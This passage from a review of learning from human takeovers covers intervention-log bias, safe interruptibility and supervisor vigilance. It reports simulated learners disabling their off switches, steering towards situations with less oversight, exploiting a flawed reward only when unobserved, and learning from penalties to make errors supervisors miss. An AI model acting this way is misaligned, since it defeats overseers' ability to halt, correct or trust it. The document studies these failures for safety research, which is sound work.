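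Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, it needs values of c and f that hold for the population in question, and separate values for groups in which they differ. Across both roads, the supervisors catch 50% of errors and take over on 2.5% of sound passes. Applying those averages to each road separately gives an error rate of 21% in town and −1% on motorways. An error rate can't be negative, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong, but wrong values of c and f often give a plausible result. For example, someone who guessed that supervisors catch 40% of motorway errors would get an error rate of 5%.

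If c equals f, takeovers are as likely on sound passes as on errors, and the formula divides by zero. If the two are close, the estimate becomes unstable. With c and f known exactly, the standard error in the example is 1.4 percentage points for town and 2.2 for motorways. If the motorway catch rate came from a check of only 50 known errors, the motorway standard error would rise to 3.6 points, and extra driving could not bring it below 2.8. Edwards and colleagues give a real example from an HIV survey in East Africa, in which 5.3% of rapid tests among pregnant participants were positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 points, mainly because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

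Estimating c requires finding errors that drew no takeover, so reviewing the takeovers is not enough. All 20 motorway takeovers in the example were justified, so a reviewer who checked only those would think the supervisors faultless, even though they had missed 80 errors. Medical researchers call the equivalent mistake verification bias, which arises when a study establishes who has a disease only among the patients selected for a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

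Even an exact correction gives only a rate. It doesn't identify the 80 missed errors, so the learner gets no new examples to train on.

### What a corrected rate leaves out

After a takeover, nobody sees what the machine would have done. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a robot washing a cup. The operator may prevent a drop, reposition the cup or finish the wash. Even if the robot then completes the job alone, the episode counts as assisted. The survey recommends that logs include the machine's proposed actions, the reason for the takeover, the outcome and who was in control at each point. Without the record of control, a learner may credit the machine with a success that depended on a person's help.

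*ValueFormer* (2026), a method for detecting robot failures, gives half weight to the frames around and during a takeover when it trains its value estimate, because the human chose the actions during the takeover. This limits the error in the estimate but doesn't show what would have happened without the takeover. Collecting more takeovers doesn't show this either, since each one interrupts the robot before the outcome is known.

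Some harms prompt no intervention. For example, a household robot's cloth might pick up grit and dull the kitchen worktop slightly with every wipe. No single wipe looks wrong, so supervisors catch none of the damage and raise no false alarms about it. The correction then becomes 0 divided by 0, however many wipes they watch. Similarly, a car may brake in a way that forces the traffic behind to brake harder, out of its supervisor's sight. If people mainly respond to stalled progress, as the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study did, a machine that causes damage while making progress on its task is especially likely to go uncorrected.

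The gate also changes over time. Suppose the takeover rate in town falls from 12.5% to about 6% in a year. The car may have improved. If its error rate has dropped to 2% and the supervisors behave as before, they will take over 65 times in 1,000 passes, and 49 of those takeovers will be false alarms. A learner that penalises every interrupted action would then be training mostly on the supervisors' mistakes. Alternatively, the car may be as bad as before and its supervisors more trusting. If they now catch half the errors and take over on 1% of sound passes, they will take over 59 times in 1,000 passes, and 50 errors will go uncorrected instead of 20. The two cases need opposite responses, even though their takeover counts are nearly the same.

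Chen and colleagues' experiments show trust alone having this effect. They compared a robot that went for the wine glass first with one that moved the bottles first to build trust, using 201 participants online and 20 with a real robot. People intervened significantly less with the robot that moved the bottles first, although neither robot ever failed.

A catch rate measured last year may therefore be wrong for this year's machine. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying difficulty that the data for evaluating a new way of making decisions come from the system it is meant to improve.

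### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to review randomly chosen moments, whether or not the supervisor stepped in. In the motorway example, reviewing 200 of the 980 passes that supervisors left alone would find about 16 errors. Scaled up to all 980, that is about 80 errors, and adding the 20 that supervisors caught gives about 100, the true total. The review also provides the catch rate and examples of missed errors to train on. Reviewers can look at more motorway passes than town passes, as long as they know each pass's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

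Random review takes a lot of labour. If the car makes one error in 10,000 passes, a reviewer has to watch 10,000 passes on average to find one. *ValueFormer* starts from the premise that a large fleet produces more failures than people can review. Its training takes 20% of frames from data with takeover-based labels and the rest from hand-labelled data, and its validation uses only hand-labelled data. Random review can also miss what supervisors miss. Footage of a single wipe will not show the dulled worktop, so somebody would have to inspect the worktop months later.

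Propensity weighting uses labels the log already contains, so it needs no new labelling. Each labelled case counts as 1 divided by the probability that a case like it receives a label. If the analyst knew the catch rates, each of the 80 town errors would count as 1.25 and each of the 20 motorway errors as 5, which gives 100 in both places. But the log alone gives only the takeover rate on each road. Weighted by those rates, the 125 town takeovers represent all 1,000 town passes, and the 20 motorway takeovers represent all 1,000 motorway passes. Since 64% of the town takeovers and all of the motorway takeovers were errors, the car seems to fail on 64% of its town passes and on every motorway pass. These weights restore the mix of roads, but they don't correct for supervisors being more likely to take over when the car makes an error.

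Andrews and Oster (2017) explain in *Weighting for External Validity* that reweighting solves the problem if the sample and the population differ only in observed variables, but in many cases they also differ in unobserved ones.

Weighting also requires that every kind of case have some chance of being labelled. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that human decisions often violate this requirement. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder suspects to learn from. Similarly, if supervisors always take over at school crossings, weighting cannot show how the car would perform there on its own.

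De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' decision as the label wherever the experts almost always agree. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children in records from a child maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania. On the real data, the method made little difference to overall accuracy. In a partly artificial version, where staff correctly dismissed the easy cases, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on those cases, and the fault showed up only when the test set included them. The method assumes that experts who agree are right, but people can agree and be mistaken, as those who stopped a capable robot from touching a wine glass were.

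An analyst who can't defend such assumptions can still report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where the decision-maker sees more than the record contains. It gives exact answers only if the labels are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. On the motorway, 20 justified takeovers in 1,000 passes show only that the error rate is between 2% and 100%. If the analyst assumes that supervisors catch at least a tenth of errors, the upper limit falls to 20%. Longer logs would hardly narrow either range, but a stronger assumption or a random review would.

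Differences between supervisors can also help. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts from the most lenient judge, whose decisions leave the most outcomes on record. The analyst takes the defendants this judge released and removes those the model rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining defendants fail with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. Similarly, a supervisor who seldom steps in leaves more of the machine's own behaviour on record, but also lets more go wrong. The comparison is fair only if cases are assigned to people more or less at random, which isn't true if a company gives its hardest routes to its most cautious supervisors.

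Two people can also judge the same passes independently, preferably from recordings, since a real takeover by one would change what the other sees. Suppose each flags 20 motorway errors and 4 of them are the same. The second person caught 4 of the first person's 20, which suggests that they catch 20% of errors and that there are 100 in total. This estimate is too low if both people have the same blind spots. If 60 of the 100 errors are invisible to both and each person catches half of the other 40, they will again flag 20 each, but with 10 in common, so the estimate will be 40, and adding passes would not correct it.

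When an operator takes over a self-driving car, the record doesn't show what the car would have done next, but simulation can estimate it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the self-driving company Waymo did this. Engineers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor data from the moment of the takeover and simulated the next few seconds. They used the software version that was in the car at the time, because later versions had benefited from the same events. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they replaced that path with a model of how a person would react. Without this step, a simulated car that slowed for a pedestrian might be hit by a following driver who had no reason to brake in reality.

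Over 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 without, Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 that occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. A list of actual collisions would have left out more than half of these contacts. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. These are the company's own figures, and it simulated each road user with a single fixed response, though real people's responses vary. Schwall and colleagues, who reported the figures, call the simulations informative but not definitive.

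The method can only replay moments when an operator stepped in, so it gives no information about errors that operators missed. It also doesn't show what the supervisor would think of the resulting trajectory. Even if the simulated car clears a cyclist by 30 centimetres, the supervisor may still have had good reason to take over.

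## Whether a learner trained on interruptions comes to avoid them

Simulating a takeover treats the machine as fixed, but designers usually train the machine further on the log, which changes it. An interruption can affect that training even if nobody scores it, because it cuts off any reward the machine was about to receive. The designer may also score it directly, with a penalty or a bonus. Either way, the machine may learn to choose actions for their effect on the supervisor rather than on the task.

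Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the trip earns nothing. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although fetching is still the more important job.

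### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns. In the limit, its own policy must do as well as the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. They describe an interruption by a rule for when it starts, a probability θ that it takes effect, and a policy the machine follows while it lasts, such as standing still. The definition requires that, for any starting rule and any interruption policy, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 and the learner still meets that standard.

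Whether a learner meets it can depend on one term in its update rule. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a courtyard, which earns 10, or take a corridor, which earns 6. It chooses at the door and earns the reward on the next step. A supervisor halts it on half of its courtyard trips, and a halted trip earns 0. With no discounting, three learning methods value the choice of the courtyard as follows:

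- **Q-learning** adds the reward for the current step to the value of the *best* action available next. In the courtyard the best action is to go on, so the choice is worth max(10, 0) = 10.
- **Sarsa** adds the value of the action that *actually* came next. Half the time that was a halt, so the choice is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and the robot takes the corridor.
- **Safe Sarsa**, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, adds the value of an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even if the supervisor forced a different one. Once the robot has stopped experimenting, the choice is worth 10 again.

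Q-learning's result depends on how the log records a halt. If the entry is "stop, reward 0", the robot learns correctly that stopping earns nothing. If the entry is "go on, reward 0", because the robot proposed going on, the value of going on falls to 5 and the Q-learner takes the corridor too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends training the value estimate on the action the machine carried out when using automatic safety filters.

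The proof also requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the supervisor halted every crossing, the robot would never learn the value of crossing. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some presses. On one of their schedules, at the nth visit to a state, the robot experiments with probability 1/√n and ignores a press with probability 1/√n. It does both with probability 1/n, and because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the robot never stops getting chances to learn. But it would ignore one press in ten at the hundredth visit and one in a hundred at the ten-thousandth, which is hard to accept in an emergency stop. The schedule is designed for a supervisor who presses every time. A supervisor who pressed only occasionally would leave the robot plenty of uninterrupted crossings even if it obeyed every press.

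The proof for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assumes a finite world in which the machine can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover worlds where damage can be irreparable. It also describes the robot's behaviour only in the limit, not after fifty halts. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised learner in any computable deterministic world, but they leave open whether methods that search directly over policies can be made safe to interrupt.

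### Two learners on one road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that the guarantee can fail when several machines learn together. In its example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by following too closely. Adam can still brake, but on a snowy day he may not dare to. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't help, because the algorithm in Bob's car treats Adam's braking as part of the environment rather than as an interruption.

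El Mhamdi and colleagues' replacement definition applies to each update, because several learners training together may never settle on a best policy. It requires that exploration continue and that the way a value estimate changes after a given state and action not depend on how often interruptions occur. Q-learners that observe everyone's actions can meet this condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game to prove that Q-learners observing only their own actions can't. In the game, two learners score a point if they choose the same number. If interruptions push one towards 0 and the other towards 1, the first learns that choosing 0 seldom scores, although it would score whenever the other was free to match it.

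They solve this by telling every learner when any of them has been interrupted and deleting those steps from the training data. The deletion is harmless only if, given the state and the actions, whether an interruption occurs doesn't depend on what happens next. If supervisors always intervened when a car arrived at a certain junction, every arrival would be deleted and the junction would seem unreachable to the learner. A supervisor who reacts to outcomes creates this problem, which is another case of data missing not at random.

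### Which learning objectives adapt

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to anything that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one, including interruptions, safety filters and damaged motors. They find that the learning objective determines how an agent responds to these modifications. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, converge on the policy that would be best without modifications. Standard Sarsa takes into account modifications at later steps but not at the current one, so it can favour situations with less oversight. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, take all modifications into account, so they can favour such situations too, as well as policies that merely look acceptable to an overseer.

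Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in three small simulated worlds. In the first, the reward function has a flaw that gives the machine extra reward for exploiting it. The machine can do a task either in simulation, without oversight, or in reality. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first checks how its policy behaves in simulation and aborts the task if the policy exploits the flaw. In the second world, a supervisor may halt the machine unless it has disabled its off switch. In the third, the machine can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes its later actions partly random.

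| Method | Test with a flawed reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Exploits the flaw openly and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Exploits the flaw openly and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | Chooses the task without oversight | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well when checked, exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

The results in the first test were the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward there, but Langlois and Everitt argue that these algorithms are the safest choices because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. The drawback, shown in the whisky test, is that a learner that ignores modifications to its actions also ignores those it should avoid, such as damage to itself.

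### What a learner loses by ignoring interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already written a correct reward function, so a halt adds no information about the reward, and the learner can safely ignore it when updating its values. But suppose the supervisor halts the delivery robot because children play in the courtyard, and the reward function doesn't mention children. After a thousand halts, a safely interruptible robot will still value the crossing at 10. It will stop whenever the supervisor presses the button, but it will set out across the courtyard again the next day.

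Ignoring interruptions can also leave a learner unreliable in the states that trigger them. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that did well, the steps under intervention contribute nothing to the adjustment. A common remedy is to train the policy to imitate the intervening actions as well.

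In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones that rely on a memory of recent observations. They left interrupted steps out of the direct policy update, because the drone hadn't carried out the action it proposed. Collisions still became more likely after the drone regained control, since its memory reflected manoeuvres its policy hadn't selected. The researchers gave the policy an input showing when a supervisor had replaced its action, and redesigned its memory to use that input. The best version cut collisions after interruptions by 74%.

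Conrad and colleagues' method doesn't make the drone indifferent to interruptions, because the value estimate still trains on the rewards earned during an override. An earlier turn that led to a low-reward override can therefore lose credit. They measured the drone's performance after it regained control but didn't test whether it came to avoid overrides.

### Penalties and bonuses

A designer who wants the robot to learn from interruptions can penalise them, as *RLIF* does by giving a negative reward when one begins. Q-learning is then no longer indifferent to interruptions, because it maximises whatever reward it receives. If the designer subtracts 10 from the reward for choosing the courtyard each time a halt follows, the choice is worth 10 − ½ × 10 = 5 on average, and the robot takes the corridor. This is the right result if the supervisor halts the robot because children are playing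 in the courtyard, but not if the supervisor only wants to keep it out of the rain.

A penalty also gives the learner no information about how to do the task. Pronovost and colleagues describe a simulated lander that its supervisor stops when it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid stops by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and when trained with *RLIF* it learned to stay up. In their analysis, only the best policy avoids all stops if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action. But if the supervisor stops just one bad action, a great many policies avoid all stops, and the penalty does not favor the useful ones.

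Their remedy, RIFT, adds a cost for departing from an earlier policy, such as one learned by imitating demonstrations. The learner then changes its behaviour to avoid stops but otherwise stays close to that policy. In their experiments, RIFT improved performance over a wide range of stopping rules, while *RLIF* did well only when the stops were highly informative. RIFT depends on the earlier policy containing useful knowledge of the task, and it may preserve faults that the stops don't reveal.

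*RLVP* (2026) found the same timidity with penalties that a program applies to specific bad actions. When the learner received penalties but no reward for the outcome, its success rate fell to zero in every run. *RLVP* recommends basing the main reward on the outcome and also rewarding the correct alternative to each penalised action. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, penalises the last few steps before an intervention, with the heaviest penalty on the final step. It does this only for the first few interventions in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward.

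A heavier penalty for interventions doesn't necessarily reduce them more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) reports a simulated task in which an automatic safeguard intervened 170 times on average without a penalty and about once with a light one. With a penalty ten times as heavy, the average was 51 and the results varied widely. The drop from 170 to about one shows only that the safeguard had less to correct, since a machine that does very little would also need few corrections.

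Human supervisors can only stop errors they notice, so the penalty also favours errors that are hard to see. In the earlier example, supervisors caught 80% of errors in town and 20% on motorways. At those rates, a car that made 100 errors of the kind they usually miss would receive 20 penalties, instead of the 80 it would receive for 100 errors of the kind they usually catch, and it would be no safer. The incentive to make errors that are hard to see gets stronger as the penalty grows relative to the reward for the task.

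Rewarding interventions creates the opposite incentive. With a bonus of 10 for each halt, choosing the courtyard would be worth 15, and the robot would still prefer the courtyard to the corridor even if a completed crossing earned only 2. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports that, without a mechanism to discourage takeovers, a car tended to drive straight towards the edge of the road because takeovers by the human expert raised its value estimates. No one had intended to reward takeovers, but a method that gives high values to human actions can also raise the values of the states that lead to them.

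### Inferring a reward from the interruption

A learner can instead treat the halt as evidence about the courtyard, using the Bayesian method described earlier. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the supervisor objects to its crossing, and a crossing is worth −5 if the supervisor objects and 10 otherwise. A supervisor who objects halts the robot 90% of the time, and one who doesn't halts it by mistake 10% of the time. Before any halt, the crossing is worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 10 = 7, so the robot chooses it over the corridor. One halt raises the probability of an objection to 69% and lowers the crossing's value to about −0.4, so the robot switches to the corridor.

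A penalised robot might also switch, but if the supervisor went home it could cross again, since nobody would be there to halt it. The other robot would still stay out, because its estimate is about the crossing itself, which preventing a halt wouldn't improve.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* uses a model of this general type, in which the probability that the supervisor intervenes depends on what they predict will happen and on the effort of stepping in.

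This approach doesn't always give the machine an incentive to accept being halted. At the start of the example, an unsupervised crossing is worth 7, while one that the supervisor can halt is worth 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 9 = 7.1, so the robot gains slightly from supervision. But a single crossing without a halt lowers the probability of an objection to about 3%. Supervision then makes the next crossing worth 8.7 instead of 9.6, because most halts would be mistakes. As in the off-switch game, the incentive to accept correction weakens as the machine becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

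*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces this trade-off to two probabilities: the machine's belief about which action the person prefers, and the chance that the person acts rationally. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine estimates the person's preferences before it chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer, and the person can press the switch only if it defers. The analysis assumes that both sides know all the parameters of the game, but a designer usually has to guess how often a supervisor makes mistakes.

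The model of the supervisor can also be wrong about what triggers an intervention. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tended to follow stalled progress, so a model that links each takeover to the robot's latest action may wrongly identify a good action as the cause. The robot would then avoid whatever it was doing when the supervisor lost patience, much as it would under a penalty. Another failure is possible if the designer keeps updating the reward from new interruptions and selects policies by their total score over the whole process. Interruptions would then affect future scores, so a policy could raise its total by influencing them.

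Some recent proposals keep the duty to stop separate from the reward. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a shutdown command works like an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task, and the machine should neither block a shutdown nor cause one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where it can't tamper with them. With such a mechanism, a designer could use halts as evidence about the reward without relying on that reward to make the machine stop. The machine could still learn to avoid situations in which people stop it, so the designer would have to check whether fewer halts meant better behaviour.

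## How fast and how reliably supervisors react

A fall in the number of halts can also mean that the supervisor has stopped noticing faults. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s how well people watch for rare events. Traffic researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking over from automated cars. These experiments give rough figures for how often supervisors miss a fault and how long they take to act on one, neither of which is recorded in an intervention log.

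### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols sometimes missed submarines that their equipment had picked up. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock test, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A single pointer moved one step each second around a blank face. Twelve times in each half-hour of a two-hour session, the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key. Participants missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour, and more than one in four in each half-hour after that.

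Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*, and they disagree about its cause. One account, associated with work by Robertson, Manly and colleagues in the 1990s, is that the task is too monotonous to hold attention, so the mind wanders. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue instead that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, noting that people rate these tasks as demanding. The cause matters in practice because a bored supervisor might benefit from more to do, while an exhausted one needs a break.

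When interpreting an intervention log, it matters whether supervisors have become worse at telling faults from sound behaviour or only more reluctant to call something a fault. If they have become worse at telling the two apart, the share of faults they catch falls towards the share of sound actions they interrupt. If they have only become more reluctant, because faults have turned out to be rare, both shares fall. In either case, a learner that assumed a constant catch rate would estimate that the machine drives better at the end of every shift than at the beginning.

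Supervisors often have other work to do, unlike Mackworth's participants. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested people in a flight simulation. One group kept an aircraft on target, managed its fuel and watched an automated engine system, which failed once during a 30-minute session. They were worse at spotting that failure than at spotting engine faults when they controlled the engines by hand, and more of them caught it when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. A group that only watched the engine system did equally well in both periods.

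People often check an automated system less than they should because it usually works, which researchers call *automation complacency*. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research, that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. A company therefore can't assume that experienced supervisors will catch nearly every problem.

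### From the request to the first touch

*Takeover time* is the time from a request or hazard to the supervisor's first controlling action. In the usual experiment, a driver sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, then an alarm sounds and researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake or steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

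That standard deviation is for 520 group averages, so individual drivers vary more. The group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while a group given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at studies that compared two conditions directly. These are the average differences for some of the conditions they examined.

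| What changed | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time limit instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

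The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each rest on five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect, although older people do worse on simple reaction tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time often reflects motivation more than ability. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore have seen the problem at once and thought it minor, or may have been looking at a phone.

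People take even longer when there is no urgency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when prompted, but only once they felt it was safe. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

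Eriksson, Banks and Stanton repeated the monitoring condition in *Transition to Manual* (2017), with 12 drivers in a Tesla on English motorways. The median response time was 3.1 seconds and the slowest was 15.4. These drivers had taken extra training for insurance reasons, and a safety driver sat beside them, so the road itself may not explain why they were quicker. The paper also cites Google's report that its professional test drivers responded to failures in 0.84 seconds on average, over 272 events. Response times measured with professionals could be several seconds too short for ordinary owners of the same car.

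Most of these takeover times are measured from an alarm, which a supervisor watching for mistakes usually doesn't get. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (de Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) makes this a central criticism of takeover research. In 93% of the takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, the driver had received a request, but in real test vehicles the human usually steps in before the system has recognised a problem. The experiments were also short, with a median driving time of 36 minutes including practice. De Winter and colleagues think the published averages may be too optimistic because participants had little time to become drowsy.

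Eriksson and colleagues put the response to a sudden event at about one second for people driving by hand. Drivers using cruise control or assisted steering needed another 1.1 to 1.5 seconds when the system failed without warning. These figures cover only people who responded. In a simulator experiment by Stanton, Young and McCaulder (1997), about a third of the drivers failed to regain control when their adaptive cruise control stopped working. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their averages also leave out participants who never reacted.

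### Hands on the wheel, and then the road

A driver can touch the controls well before understanding what is happening. Some of the experiments measure reaction time only until the driver has turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down. A driver startled by an alarm can do either without having seen the obstacle.

In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. At 72 km/h, a car would travel 700 to 800 metres in that time. Drivers looked at the road ahead more consistently and steered more steadily when the handover came at a predictable time than when it came because they had looked away.

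People can also react faster while understanding the situation less. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave distracted drivers either five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but handled the situation worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a short takeover time may be a sign of danger, since people react fastest when they have little time left and may then brake or swerve too hard.

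This weakens the assumption that the human's action is worth imitating. A learner most needs the opening seconds of a takeover because they are closest to the machine's error, but the driver may still be working out where the other cars are. A hard swerve at that moment may not be what the driver would choose with a clear view of the traffic. If the driver then wanders within the lane for half a minute, that isn't a preference either.

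### One dangerous command among many routine ones

A supervisor who approves actions in advance doesn't need to react quickly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and then waits for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes an experiment on how carefully people answer. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because the post announces that an automatic check will replace most of these prompts by default, and the case for that change is stronger if people review commands badly.

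A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

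The fall resembles Mackworth's, but it may have other causes. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen dozens of harmless commands and had good reason to expect another. The testers who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early, for instance if careless testers got through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the command was randomized.

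Even early on, about five testers in six approved the command, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may not have read the command, and others may not have understood it. They also had no project of their own to lose, which could have made them less careful than a programmer working on a live database. In ordinary use, however, people also approve nearly every prompt.

An approval therefore tells a learner very little about whether the user wanted the command to run. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that a user objects to a certain command, and that a user without objections always approves it. If users who object refuse only 13.6% of the time, as the testers did, an approval lowers the chance of an objection to just 46%. At the late-session refusal rate of 5%, an approval lowers that chance only to 49%.

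Unlike studying a log, planting a known fault measures the catch rate directly. If the 13.6% catch rate applied to some group of users, each dangerous command they refused would represent about seven they had encountered, or about twenty late in a session. But a catch rate for blatant commands in a test may not apply to subtle ones in real work.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system made a mistake. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Accident Report* identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a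 video.

The automated system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. It changed its classification of her several times and couldn't predict her path, because its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Going by the average in Zhang and colleagues' review, a driver alerted at that point would have responded about a second and a half too late. An attentive operator wouldn't have had to wait for the system, and the NTSB concluded that such an operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or at least reduce its force.

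The operator took the steering wheel about 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. If the car had logged a row every 0.2 seconds, as Peng and colleagues do for their robots, the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact would fill 28 rows. The last row would show the takeover, and the other 27 would show no intervention. A learner that counted non-intervention as approval would treat those 27 rows as good driving, although they cover the whole period in which the system failed to identify what it was approaching.

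The NTSB also faulted Uber for failing to guard against complacency among its operators. Fortune noted that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A second person might have watched the road, or noticed that the first one wasn't watching it. If one operator intervenes less often than two, the drop in logged interventions could look like an improvement in the car.

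### Blaming the wrong stretch of road

Even an alert supervisor takes time to react, so the log records the intervention after its cause. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the supervisor brakes two seconds after the car does something they dislike, the car has moved 40 metres, and a log with five rows per second shows the intervention ten rows after the cause. A learner that penalises only the action under way when the supervisor braked will penalise whatever the car was doing 40 metres further on. By then the car may have begun to correct itself, in which case the learner penalises the correction.

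Designers can shift the correction back in time before training on it, but no single shift suits every takeover. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts a delay of 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent takeover and 3.43 seconds for the same takeover with low urgency. At 20 metres per second, those delays correspond to 43 and 69 metres. A shift chosen for urgent takeovers would place the correction 26 metres after the cause in low-urgency ones. Delays also varied more in conditions where the average delay was longer, so the cause of a low-urgency takeover is harder to locate.

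Some events are over before the supervisor can act. The car in the cyclist example is 12 metres behind and closing at 22 km/h, so it draws level in about two seconds. Zhang and colleagues collected group averages of drivers' reaction times, which had a mean of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, and most of those drivers had heard an alarm. Many supervisors who dislike the pass would therefore brake alongside the cyclist or not at all. Supervisors are more likely to intervene when a fault develops slowly than when it lasts a second, so the machine's brief mistakes will tend to look rarer in the log than they are.

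### What silence means when nobody may be looking

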